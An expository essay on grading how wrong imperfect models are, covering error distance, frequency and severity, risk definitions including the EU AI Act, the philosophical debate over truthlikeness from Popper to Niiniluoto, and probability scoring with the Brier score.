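# Graded measures of error in imperfect models and their use in safety-critical decisions

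## Why a false model can still be good enough

A model is a description, equation, program or trained network that stands in for some part of the world, which philosophers of science call its target. Examples include a billiard-ball picture of a gas, a wooden car in a wind tunnel and a computer simulation of the climate. Every useful model is false in some respect, yet people trust some of them with insulin doses, vehicles and spacecraft. A graded measure of error is one way to decide which models deserve that trust. It weights errors by their distance from the truth or by the harm they can do, instead of counting them all equally.

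### False by design

Some of a model's falsehood comes from idealization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes as deliberately simplifying or distorting something complicated to make it easier to handle or understand. A scientist can leave things out, as in the classical model of the planets, which gives each planet's position over time and ignores its other properties. A scientist can also add known falsehoods, such as an ice rink without friction or a market of omniscient buyers. The planetary model does this too, since it treats the planets as ideal spheres. The modeller can often remove a distortion later, for example by restoring the friction, though some philosophers hold that certain models stop working without their distortions.

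Even a scale model, which looks like the most faithful kind of model, needs careful interpretation. A ship's water resistance is not 100 times that of its 1:100 model, and working out the actual relation requires a separate study.

Limited training data are a further source of error in trained networks. Developers adjust a network's parameters, its internal numbers, to fit a set of examples, but a good fit on those examples guarantees little about a case unlike any of them.

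The statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong, but some are useful. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the full saying to a paper he published in 1978. Box also remarked that "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." This second remark, quoted on the website Meaningness, is arguably more helpful in practice because it ranks errors by seriousness.

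In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) answered a correspondent who had told him that every century's science turns out to be wrong, so ours must be wrong too. He used the shape of the Earth as his example. A flat surface curves by 0 inches per mile, and a sphere of the Earth's size curves by about 8. A model that includes the Earth's bulge at the equator gives a curvature that varies between 7.973 and 8.027 inches per mile. Measurements from a satellite launched in 1958 then revealed a slight pear shape, which changes the curvature by millionths of an inch per mile. All these theories are strictly false, but each correction was far smaller than the one before.

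Asimov thought the 8 inches mattered because the difference grows with distance. The ground falls away from a level line roughly as the square of the distance, so a drop of 8 inches after one mile becomes about a mile and a quarter after a hundred miles. Treating the Earth as flat is therefore accurate enough for laying out a garden but not for navigating an ocean voyage.

### Three meanings of "how wrong"

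The gardener and the navigator have the same false theory, equally far from the truth, but only one of them comes to harm. A model's error therefore needs more than one measure. Distance is how far the model's output lies from the truth, frequency is how often the output is wrong at all, and severity is how much harm an error can do when someone or something acts on it.

Distance from the truth is easiest to grasp for measurements, but philosophers have extended the idea to claims and whole theories under the name truthlikeness. For example, the solar system has eight planets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "nine" is much closer to the truth than "nine billion".

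An example with two clocks shows how these questions differ. One clock is always two minutes slow. The other is exact all year except for one hour, when it is sixty minutes slow. A traveller uses one of them to catch trains and always allows five minutes to spare.

| | Always two minutes slow | Exact except for one hour a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings that are wrong | 100% | about 0.011% (1 hour in 8,760) |
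| Average error | 2 minutes | about 0.4 seconds |
| Largest error | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Result for the traveller | catches every train | misses any train in the bad hour |

The first clock is better for the traveller, even though the second has fewer wrong readings and a smaller average error. The first clock's error never exceeds the five-minute margin, and a traveller who knows about it can correct it by adding two minutes. The second clock's fault is very hard to discover. Someone who checks it at 1,000 random moments in the year has roughly an 89 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

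This doesn't make the slow clock better in itself. Someone who wants to put accurate times on old photographs, and hasn't noticed that the slow clock is two minutes behind, would be better off with the other clock. The distance and frequency of a clock's errors depend only on the clock and the time of day, but their severity also depends on what its owner is going to do.

In *The Two Clocks*, Carroll jokingly compares a stopped clock with one that loses a minute a day by counting how often each is right. The stopped clock is right twice a day, while the losing clock is right only about once every two years, when it has lost a full twelve hours (720 minutes). Average error doesn't favor the losing clock either if the owner never adjusts the clocks, since both are wrong by three hours on average over a full cycle. The losing clock is still more useful because its error grows slowly and predictably,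 so an owner who sets it right once a week is never more than seven minutes out.

Early in 2018, a power shortfall in the area of Serbia and Kosovo lowered the average frequency of the continental European grid. Clocks that keep time by the grid's frequency fell behind, presumably making some people late. *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), a statement from ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators, put the delay at close to six minutes. According to *European clocks slowed by lag in continent's power grid* (2018), the problem mostly affected radio alarms, oven clocks and heating timers.

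In the other case, in 1991, an American Patriot air-defence battery was guarding Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. As GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains, the system predicted where an incoming Scud missile would next appear from the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. It then processed only the part of the radar beam around that place. The internal clock counted in tenths of a second, and the computer cut off a little of each value when it converted the count, so the error grew for as long as the system ran. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the error after 100 hours as 0.3433 seconds, or about one part in a million. Europe's oven clocks were wrong by about a thousand times as many seconds. But in 0.3433 seconds, a missile travelling at 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO uses as an illustration,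 covers more than a third of a mile. GAO found that the battery had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Most travellers would rather run two miles to the station and arrive three-quarters of an hour early than stroll there and watch the train leave, though Jerome, in *Clocks*, could not decide which was more irritating.

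In detection systems, the corresponding errors are false negatives, where the system misses something real, and false positives, where it reports something that isn't there. A smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fire has produced a false negative, and one that goes off over burnt toast has produced a false positive. For smoke alarms, the false negative is plainly worse. For an email spam filter, the false positive is usually worse because it may hide a job offer, while a false negative leaves an advertisement in the inbox. An error rate that adds the two kinds together doesn't show which one a system tends to make.

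### Probability and severity together

Severity alone is a poor guide too, because one can imagine almost anything going badly wrong. The clock that is exact except for one hour a year has about 1 chance in 8,760 of being wrong at a random moment. If the consequence is a missed train, most people would keep the clock. If it controls a pump that delivers a drug every hour of the year, the pump will certainly be running during the wrong hour, so the decision depends on whether a dose given an hour late can hurt the patient.

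Risk usually means probability and severity taken together. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines it as the whole list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each entry in the list is a scenario with its probability and its damage.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one in ten chance of a single death and a one in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both give 0.1 deaths, but few people would call the two situations the same. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage, such as one death or more, ten or more, or a thousand or more. To draw it, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and, for each level, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The product gives only the average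 damage, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe when most outcomes are harmless.

They also counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Knowing about the clock's two-minute fault gives its user the same advantage. A critic complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. In response, they added a category called "other" and assigned it a probability from whatever evidence there is. This is more honest than leaving the category out, but it does not show how severe the unlisted scenarios would be.

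*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act uses the same pairing, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

### What grading can change

A graded measure produces a score or a ranking, but deciding whether to use a model also requires an acceptance rule, which is a condition the model must meet before people may use it. The rule may set a maximum error rate or a maximum average error. It may also forbid certain errors entirely, so that a single one rules the model out however good the rest of its record is. Philosophers call a model adequate for purpose when it very probably achieves a stated goal for stated users, and an acceptance rule is in effect a test for that.

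Grading a model's error could affect a safety-critical decision by changing which of two models ranks higher, how much use people allow a model, or whether the model passes at all.

Suppose a landlord tests two smoke alarms 1,000 times each. Alarm A gives 30 false alarms and misses no fires. Alarm B gives 8 false alarms and misses 2 fires. By simple count B is better, with 10 errors against 30. If a missed fire counts as much as *w* false alarms, A still scores 30 and B scores 8 + 2*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 11, so A is better for anyone who thinks a missed fire is worse than eleven false alarms. The landlord can't get *w* from the test results, and setting it arbitrarily high isn't safe, because tenants who hear too many false alarms take the battery out.

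The new ranking may still not change any decision. If the landlord's rule is "no more than 5 per cent errors", both alarms pass with or without the weighting, and if the shop stocks only alarm B, there is nothing to rank. The weights affect acceptance only if they are part of the rule. For example, if *w* is 50 and the maximum score is 50, A passes with 30 and B fails with 108. The landlord could also allow B in a garden shed or beside a second alarm, but forbid it as the only alarm in a bedroom.

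Grading errors by size can make a rule more lenient. A clock that is two minutes slow always fails a rule against wrong readings, but it passes a rule that allows errors of up to five minutes. Much of the case for using false models depends on rules that allow errors up to a limit.

The EU AI Act is a large-scale example of basing permissions on a grade. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes its four tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk uses under tight regulation, limited-risk uses with transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses that the Act leaves largely unregulated. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters among the applications with few or no rules. The tiers classify uses rather than measure the errors of particular models, so a good spam filter and a bad one belong to the same tier.

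### Where there is no number to compare

The clocks make grading look easier than it generally is, because everyone agrees on what a minute is. Meaningness uses an amplifier to show what such agreement makes possible. The simplest model of an amplifier is a straight line,

V_out = μ × V_in + V_0,

where μ is the amplification and V_0 is the output when the input is zero. A real amplifier departs from the line, but an engineer can measure both voltages and find the largest gap between them over a given range of inputs. That gap is an error bound, and the range is the model's domain of applicability. Outside the range the promise lapses: with enough input voltage the components start to melt, and the error has no limit.

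Most knowledge has no such bound. A stretch of DNA may be a gene, or "sort of" a gene, but nobody can say it is a gene to within 2 per cent. Severity can also be hard to quantify. People can count deaths and add up repair bills, but *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement even though the word "risk" implies a quantity.

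Mistakes can be graded to some extent without numbers. A panel of doctors may agree that one mistake is worse than another without agreeing by how much, which is enough to sort mistakes into mild, moderate and grave but not to add them up. To do that, somebody has to choose how many moderate mistakes count as much as one grave one, a ratio like the eleven false alarms above. For general-purpose AI, there is often little evidence to guide the choice. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and finds that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks.

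## How philosophers measure closeness to the truth

Philosophers who study truthlikeness try to grade how close claims are to the truth when the claims contain no number, such as a theory of what atoms are made of. Most of their arguments arise even in a simple weather example that the logician Pavel Tichý used in 1974. The weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which makes eight possible states. In the example, the whole truth is that it is hot, rainy and windy.

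A complete report, such as "cold, rainy and windy", fits exactly one of the eight states. A vaguer claim fits several. For example, "hot" fits four because it doesn't specify whether it is rainy or windy. "Hot or cold" fits all eight, so it cannot be false, but it gives no information about the weather. Logicians call such a claim a tautology.

The tautology "hot or cold" shows why truthlikeness is different from probability. A forecaster who cared only about never being wrong would choose it every day, because its probability is 1. If all eight states are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "hot, rainy and windy" is only 1 in 8.

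Karl Popper, the first philosopher to take the problem seriously, preferred bold theories, which say more and are therefore less likely to be true. He also thought that most scientific theories are false and that scientists will eventually replace them, so he had to explain how replacing one false theory with another could be progress. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the planets move in circles. His theory still seems closer to the truth than Ptolemy's. It also seems better than the bare statement that planets move in orbits, even though that statement is true.

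Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, list several conditions that philosophers have proposed for a good measure. Four of them, applied to the weather, are:

- One false claim can be closer to the truth than another. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three.
- A false claim can be closer to the truth than a true one. "Hot, rainy and still" is a more useful description of the day than "hot or cold".
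- Of two true claims, the more informative one is always closer. "Hot and rainy" is better than "hot".
- Of two false claims, the more informative one may be further away. "Cold and dry" is worse than "cold".

These look harmless, but only the first holds on every current approach.

### Popper's definition and why it fails

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper compared theories by their consequences, meaning all the statements that must be true if the theory is true. The consequences of "cold, rainy and windy" include "cold", "cold and rainy" and "rainy or still". Some of these are true and some are false. On Popper's definition, a theory A is at least as close to the truth as a theory B if two conditions hold:

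- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A;
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.

Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and either A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

The definition works well for true claims. "Hot and rainy" has all the consequences of "hot" and more, all of them true, so it is closer to the truth. The whole truth is closer than any other claim, and a tautology is the furthest of the true claims.

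However, Popper's definition fails when both claims are false, and those are the claims he needed to compare. Consider the reports "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and windy", where "cold" and "dry" are errors. The first report has one error and the second has two, so the first should be closer to the truth. It implies the true statement "rainy", which the second does not. But it also implies the false statement "cold", and therefore "cold and rainy", which is false and does not follow from the second report. This violates Popper's second condition, because the better report has a false consequence that the worse one lacks.

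His first condition fails too. The worse report has the false consequence "dry", so it also has the consequence "if it is cold, then it is dry". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true because the day is hot. It does not follow from the better report, "cold, rainy and windy", so the worse report has a true consequence that the better one lacks.

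The same thing happens with any false theory. Tichý and David Miller independently published the proof in 1974. *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie, 1986) reports that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but did not publish it. The steps below follow *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022). Let A and B be false theories, and let *f* be a false consequence of A.

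1. Suppose A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Then "*a* and *f*" is a false consequence of A. It can't be a consequence of B, because *a* would then follow from B as well. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Then "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and it follows from B, because *g* does. It can't follow from A, because together with *f* it would give *g*. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

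For one false theory, A, to be closer to the truth than another, B, it must have at least one more truth or one fewer falsehood. But adding a truth also adds a falsehood, and removing a falsehood also removes a truth. So by this measure, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another, however few mistakes it contains.

Counting consequences instead of checking whether one set contains the other doesn't help. With eight states there are 256 different claims, one for each set of states. A false complete report entails the 128 claims that fit its own state, and half of those also fit the true state. Each of the seven false reports therefore has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, so "hot, rainy and still" gets the same score as "cold, dry and still".

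If one theory can be as close to the truth as another only when it has no false consequences that the other lacks, then no false theory can be as close as a tautology, because a tautology has no false consequences. Newton's physics, which is strictly false, would be no closer to the truth than the tautology "hot or cold".

Popper responded that a precise definition was not necessary, which Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. But Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, argues that an informal comparison is enough to make sense of the history of science. It may be all a historian needs to say that Copernicus improved on Ptolemy, but it is less help to two people who disagree about which of two theories is closer to the truth, because it gives them nothing to calculate.

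### Counting only the truths

One possible response, which tempted Popper, is to ignore the false consequences and compare only the true ones. This does allow some false claims to be closer to the truth than others, but it favours the wrong ones. A forecaster who wrongly says "cold" could count as closer to the truth by getting the rain and the wind wrong too, because "cold" has 8 true consequences, "cold and dry" has 32, and "cold, dry and still" has 64.

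This happens because even a wild guess has true consequences. "Cold and dry" entails "dry or windy", which is true because it is windy but does not follow from "cold" alone. Any detail that makes a false theory more specific has the same effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who falsely believes that there are nine planets would count as improving this theory by adding that all of them are made of green cheese. Philosophers call this problem the child's play objection because improving a theory this way is so easy.

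Miller ran into a version of this problem when he tried to define a proper distance between theories. In *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance* (1977), the distance between two claims is, in effect, the set of states that fit one claim but not the other. "Cold" and the whole truth differ on five states, the four cold ones and the true one. "Cold, dry and still" differs from the whole truth on only two of those five, so it counts as closer, even though it makes three errors and "cold" makes only one. Miller admitted that there were plenty of reasons to be unhappy with this result, but it still followed when he weakened his assumptions.

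All these proposals belong to what philosophers call the content approach, in which truthlikeness depends only on whether a claim is true and how informative it is. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Adding information to the false claim "cold" can give "cold, rainy and windy", which is an improvement, or "cold, dry and still", which is not. The content approach rates these two claims as equally truthlike, because both are false and they are equally informative.

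### Leaving out irrelevant consequences

The proof against Popper used some odd consequences. On a hot day, nobody would mark down "cold, rainy and windy" once for "cold" and again for "cold and rainy", or give credit to "cold, dry and windy" because "if it is cold, then it is dry" is true whenever it is not cold. Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's definition as a Pareto criterion, a rule that prefers one option to another when it is better in some respect and worse in none. Such a rule still needs a sensible list of respects in which to compare theories.

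The consequence approach tries to supply one. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner first proposed their version in 1987 and returned to it in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts but not for consequence-accounts* (2010). They break a claim down into its smallest relevant pieces. A piece can be a basic fact such as "rainy", or an "or" statement such as "hot or rainy" when nothing shorter in the claim implies it. They leave out "cold and rainy" because it only repeats two pieces, and padding such as "dry or hot" when the claim already contains "dry".

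On the shorter lists, "cold, rainy and windy" has two true pieces, "rainy" and "windy", and one false piece, "cold". "Cold, dry and windy" has one true piece, "windy", and two false ones, "cold" and "dry". The first report has every truth that the second has plus one more, and it has one fewer falsehood, so it is closer to the truth by Popper's own rule, as it should be. The child's play objection no longer applies either, because adding "dry" to "cold" now adds a falsehood and no truth.

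Many pairs of claims still cannot be compared. For example, "cold, rainy and windy" has two true pieces that "hot" lacks, but "hot" has a true piece that the longer report lacks, so neither list of true pieces contains the other. A false claim also still cannot be closer to the truth than a tautology, because it has at least one false piece and the tautology has none.

Schurz and Weingartner dealt with both problems by giving each piece a weight and adding the weights up. A vague piece gets less credit than a definite one. In the three-fact weather, an "or" statement with *k* parts, of which *v* are true, scores

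(*v* / *k*) × (4 − *k*)! / 3!

as long as at least one part is true. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. "Hot" has one part, which is true, so it scores 1. "Hot or dry" has two parts, one of them true, and scores ½ × 2/6, or 1/6. "Hot or dry or windy" has three parts, two of them true, and scores ⅔ × 1/6, or 1/9. The scores fall as the claims become less informative, which is what the condition about true claims requires. The method assumes that a claim has a finite number of relevant pieces, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realistic scientific theory needs a much richer language than three yes-or-no facts.

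### Counting the facts that differ

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, working separately, started from possible states of the weather rather than the consequences of claims. On this likeness approach, the distance between two states is the number of facts on which they differ. If the true state is "hot, rainy and windy", then "hot, rainy and still" is at distance 1 from the truth, "cold, dry and windy" is at distance 2, and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. Of the eight possible states, one is at distance 0, three at distance 1, three at distance 2, and one at distance 3.

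This is enough to score the complete reports. Vaguer claims are harder to score because they fit several states at different distances from the truth. "Hot" fits four states: the true one at distance 0, two at distance 1, and "hot, dry and still" at distance 2. To score it, we have to choose how to combine these four distances into one number.

Hilpinen looked at the nearest and the furthest of the states. He called one claim closer than another if it did at least as well on both and better on one. Under this rule no falsehood can beat a truth, because the nearest state of any true claim is the truth itself. Later proposals use numbers instead:

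- The min-max average is the distance of the nearest state plus the distance of the furthest, divided by two. Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested it in 1977. For "hot" it is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.
- The plain average, which Tichý and Graham Oddie favoured, adds up the distances of all the states and divides by the number of states. For "hot" it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.0. For "cold", whose states are at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3, it is 2.0.
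- The min-sum average, a later proposal of Niiniluoto's, is the distance of the nearest state plus the sum of all the distances, divided by two. For "hot" it is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives plain averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but these do not follow from its own distances. To show that a falsehood can be closer to the truth than a true statement, it compares the false "hot, rainy and still", at 1.0, with the true "hot", but the two are tied. The general claim still holds, because "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth than the tautology, which has an average of 1.5.

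The table gives the distance from the truth for seven claims, so a smaller number is better.

| Claim | True or false | Min-max average | Plain average | Min-sum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and still | false | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot | true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hot or dry or windy | true | 1.5 | 1.43 | 5.0 |
| Hot or dry | true | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Hot or cold (tautology) | true | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
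| Cold and dry | false | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | false | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each measure gives wrong results in some cases. The min-max average gives "hot or dry", "hot or dry or windy" and the tautology the same score, because all three fit both the true state and the state with three errors. A forecaster who correctly rules out one or two of the states in between therefore scores no better than one who rules out nothing.

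The plain average uses every state, but it makes "hot or dry" further from the truth than "hot or dry or windy". This breaks the condition that a more informative truth is always closer, since both claims are true and the first is more informative. The longer claim adds only one state, "cold, rainy and windy", which is at distance 1 and so lowers the average.

The min-sum average orders true claims correctly but not false ones. "Cold, dry and still" scores 3.0, "cold and dry" scores 3.5 and "cold" scores 4.5, so adding errors improves the score, which is the child's play problem again. This is partly because a sum over several states is much larger than any single distance. Niiniluoto's full version divides the nearest distance and the sum by their largest possible values, here 3 and 12. The scores are then 0.50 for "cold", 0.54 for "cold and dry" and 0.63 for "cold, dry and still", which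 is the right order. But the tautology now also scores 0.50, so "cold" is rated no worse than saying nothing.

### Which average is right?

Philosophers call this choice the extension problem, because it is about how to extend a distance between single states to claims that fit many states. Schurz and Weingartner regard it as the main defect of the likeness approach. They think that people's intuitions don't settle the choice and that there is no objective way to make it.

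Part of the disagreement is about method. Tichý trusted clear judgements about particular cases and rejected any measure that conflicted with them. Popper and Miller distrusted such judgements and gave more weight to general principles, such as that the more informative of two true statements is always closer to the truth. Niiniluoto wanted to adjust the judgements and the principles until they were consistent.

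The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the number of planets, which is eight, to argue against the principle that a more informative truth is never further from the whole truth than a less informative one. The claims "10 to 20 planets", "11 to 20", and so on up to "exactly 20" become more informative and, intuitively, further from the truth. With "or 9" added to each, they are still false and still seem to get worse. Adding "or 8" instead makes each claim true, but it would be strange if this made the series steadily get better, so the principle may be false.

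This weakens the principle, but it doesn't show that the plain average is the right measure. On the plain average, "8, or 10 to 20" is at distance 6.4 from the truth, "8, or 17 to 20" is at 8.4, and "8 or 20" is at 6.0. The distance rises and then falls, which fits neither the principle nor the argument.

Cevolani and Festa provide stronger, and unexpected, support for the plain average. They started from Popper's idea of weighing true consequences against false ones, but they also counted partial consequences. "Hot or rainy" doesn't entail "hot", but it raises the share of hot states from a half to two-thirds, because four of the six states it fits are hot. Their score rises when a claim raises the share of states with a true feature, and falls when it raises the share with a false one. The score is 1 for the whole truth, 0 for a tautology, −1 for the report with three errors, and about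 0.22 for "hot or rainy".

They proved that their score always ranks claims in the same order as the plain average. In the three-fact weather example, their score equals 1 minus two-thirds of the average distance. Two philosophical approaches with different starting points therefore lead to the same measure, with the same weakness for true "or" statements.

Experts disagree even on simple cases. Cevolani and Festa consider whether someone who wrongly says "cold" would do better to say "cold or still", which is also false but commits them to less. On the plain average they would, since the distance from the truth falls from 2.0 to 1.83. Niiniluoto told Cevolani and Festa that he saw no improvement, because the nearest state is one error away in both cases and the vaguer claim is less informative.

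Zwart and Franssen (2007) argued in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* that the approaches cannot be combined in a way that satisfies everybody. They treated content and likeness as voters who rank the same theories differently, then applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Schurz and Weingartner replied that the result applies to accounts based on possible states but not to accounts based on consequences.

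Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, objected that Zwart and Franssen's definitions of the approaches did not fit the standard examples. Using his own definitions, he proved that the three approaches are barely compatible. A strong form of the likeness approach cannot be combined with the demands of either of the other two without bringing back Popper's original defect. The four conditions listed at the start are less demanding, and Cevolani and Festa report that Schurz and Weingartner's weighted score meets all of them.

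### How three errors become one

Miller's best-known objection to the likeness approach concerns the list of facts itself. Suppose a group of forecasters doesn't use the words "rainy" and "windy". They use "hot" and two other words:

- The weather is *minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy, or cold and dry. In other words, it is hot if and only if it is rainy.
- The weather is *arizonan* if it is hot and windy, or cold and still. In other words, it is hot if and only if it is windy.

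These forecasters can describe all eight states just as precisely as anyone else. But when they count errors, they get different results.

| Report in the usual words | Errors | The same report in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
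| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

In the new wording, the report that was wrong on every point has one error, and the report that was nearly right has three. A report's distance from the truth therefore apparently depends on the choice of words, even though whether it is true does not.

Calling "minnesotan" an artificial word built out of two natural ones doesn't answer the objection on logical grounds, because the new forecasters can say the same about "rainy", which in their language means "hot if and only if minnesotan". The objection applies to the consequence approach as well as the likeness approach, because which statements count as basic pieces also depends on the language. Oddie pointed out in a 1996 encyclopedia entry that similar arguments threaten many other notions, including accuracy and the fit between a theory and its data.

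One serious reply is that some properties are more fundamental than others. On this view, heat, rain and wind are real features of the world, while "minnesotan" groups two kinds of weather that have little in common. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that finding the genuine properties was a job for developed science, so the best guide to them would be the basic terms of our best physical theory.

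This reply makes truthlikeness harder to estimate. Someone who doesn't know the truth can still work out a claim's expected truthlikeness by averaging over the possible truths, weighting each by its probability. (Philosophers dispute whether truthlikeness can fit with the usual scores for probability forecasts; Mărginean (2026) argues in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* that it can.) But the calculation needs a list of facts to check the claim against. Suppose we know only that it is raining. If the facts are listed in the usual words, "cold, rainy and windy" has one error fewer than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the temperature and wind. If they are listed in the new words, this isn't guaranteed, and on the actual day "cold, rainy and windy" has one error more. Defenders of real properties answer that there can be evidence about which properties are real, such as whether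 they play a part in causes and effects. One could then give each possible list a probability as well.

Tichý replied in 1978 that sentences in the two languages don't mean the same thing. In the usual words, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one respect, but their supposed translations differ in three. If being close to certain other possibilities is part of what makes a possibility the one it is, then at least one of the translations must be wrong. Both error counts can then be correct, because they are about different things.

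A serious problem with this reply is that two groups of forecasters could look out of the same window, draw corresponding conclusions, and end up at very different distances from the truth, with no way to say which group had done better. The problem would also arise in real science, where physicists can write classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities, and normally regard the results as one theory. To avoid the problem, a defender of Tichý's reply would have to say that some sets of concepts are better than others, which is the claim the first reply started from.

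### The same weather for a crane operator

The measures so far give heat, rain and wind equal weight. Someone who has to act on a forecast may have good reason to weight them differently, as in the following invented case.

A crane operator can work in heat and rain, but a strong wind can swing a load into a building. She therefore counts an error about the wind ten times as much as an error about the temperature or the rain. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the report "hot, rainy and still" has one error and scores 10, while "cold, dry and windy" has two errors and scores 2. The first report is closer to the truth if all errors count equally, but it is five times as bad for the crane operator. Any weight above two for the wind reverses the order.

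A farmer who wants to dry hay could instead give the weight of ten to rain. With his weights, "hot, rainy and still" scores 1 and "cold, dry and windy" scores 11. The weights depend on what the farmer and the crane operator plan to do, so further study of the weather would not reveal them.

Which words are natural can even depend on what they are used for. A gardener may have a plant that scorches in hot, dry weather and rots in cold, wet weather. She needs to know whether the weather is minnesotan. This doesn't answer Miller's objection, which was about closeness to the truth and not about usefulness, but it does give a person with a definite task grounds for choosing one list of facts over another.

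However, weights alone do not turn a distance into a measure of harm. "Hot and rainy" is true but omits the wind, so it fits two states, one at distance 0 and the other at distance 10. Their plain average is 5, which is worse than the 2 for "cold, dry and windy". Whether "hot and rainy" is also more harmful depends on the operator, who can check the wind gauge before lifting anything if she notices the omission.

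A distance also doesn't show the direction of an error, which mattered for the smoke alarms. A forecast of still air on a windy day and a forecast of wind on a still day are both 10 units from the truth, but people who act on the second lose only a morning's work.

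## Scoring probability forecasts that are nearly right

The crane operator can't work out how far tomorrow's forecast is from the truth, because tomorrow's weather hasn't happened yet. The same problem arises with almost any model when somebody has to decide whether to use it. People can try to estimate in advance how close the model is to the truth, or they can score its past forecasts against what happened and use the results to decide how far to trust the next one.

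### Estimating closeness in advance

One such estimate is expected truthlikeness, the average over possible truths mentioned earlier. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, writes it for a claim H on evidence E as

ver(H/E) = Σ P(C_i/E) × Tr(H, C_i).

Each C_i is one possible whole truth, P(C_i/E) is its probability given the evidence E, and Tr(H, C_i) is how close H would be to the truth if C_i were true. The sum is over all the C_i.

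Imagine a storm that will probably either miss a harbour or hit it with full force. The evidence gives a 45 per cent chance of no storm, 10 per cent of a moderate one and 45 per cent of a severe one. Let a correct claim have a closeness of 1, a claim that is one step out ½, and a claim that is two steps out 0. Then:

- "No storm" has an expected truthlikeness of 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × ½ + 0.45 × 0 = 0.50, and "severe" has the same.
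- "Moderate" has 0.45 × ½ + 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × ½ = 0.55.

The least probable claim has the highest expected truthlikeness, because it can never be more than one step wrong. Expected truthlikeness can even be high for a claim that has no chance of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the example of "there are seven planets", which we know to be false but nearly right.

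This may suit a historian of science, and Niiniluoto uses it to distinguish real progress towards the truth from the progress that current evidence suggests. It is less suitable for the harbour master. If sandbags stop a moderate storm but not a severe one, preparing for "moderate" wastes the sandbags nine times out of ten. He would do better with the three probabilities than with the single claim that is closest to the truth on average.

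### The Brier score and honest forecasts

A forecast that gives a probability for every outcome needs a different kind of score. The best-known one comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. For each outcome, take the forecast probability *p* and subtract *o*, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (*p_i* − *o_i*)².

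Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a probability of 20 per cent to no storm, 30 per cent to a moderate storm and 50 per cent to a severe one, and the storm is severe, the score is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives 100 per cent to a wrong outcome scores 2.

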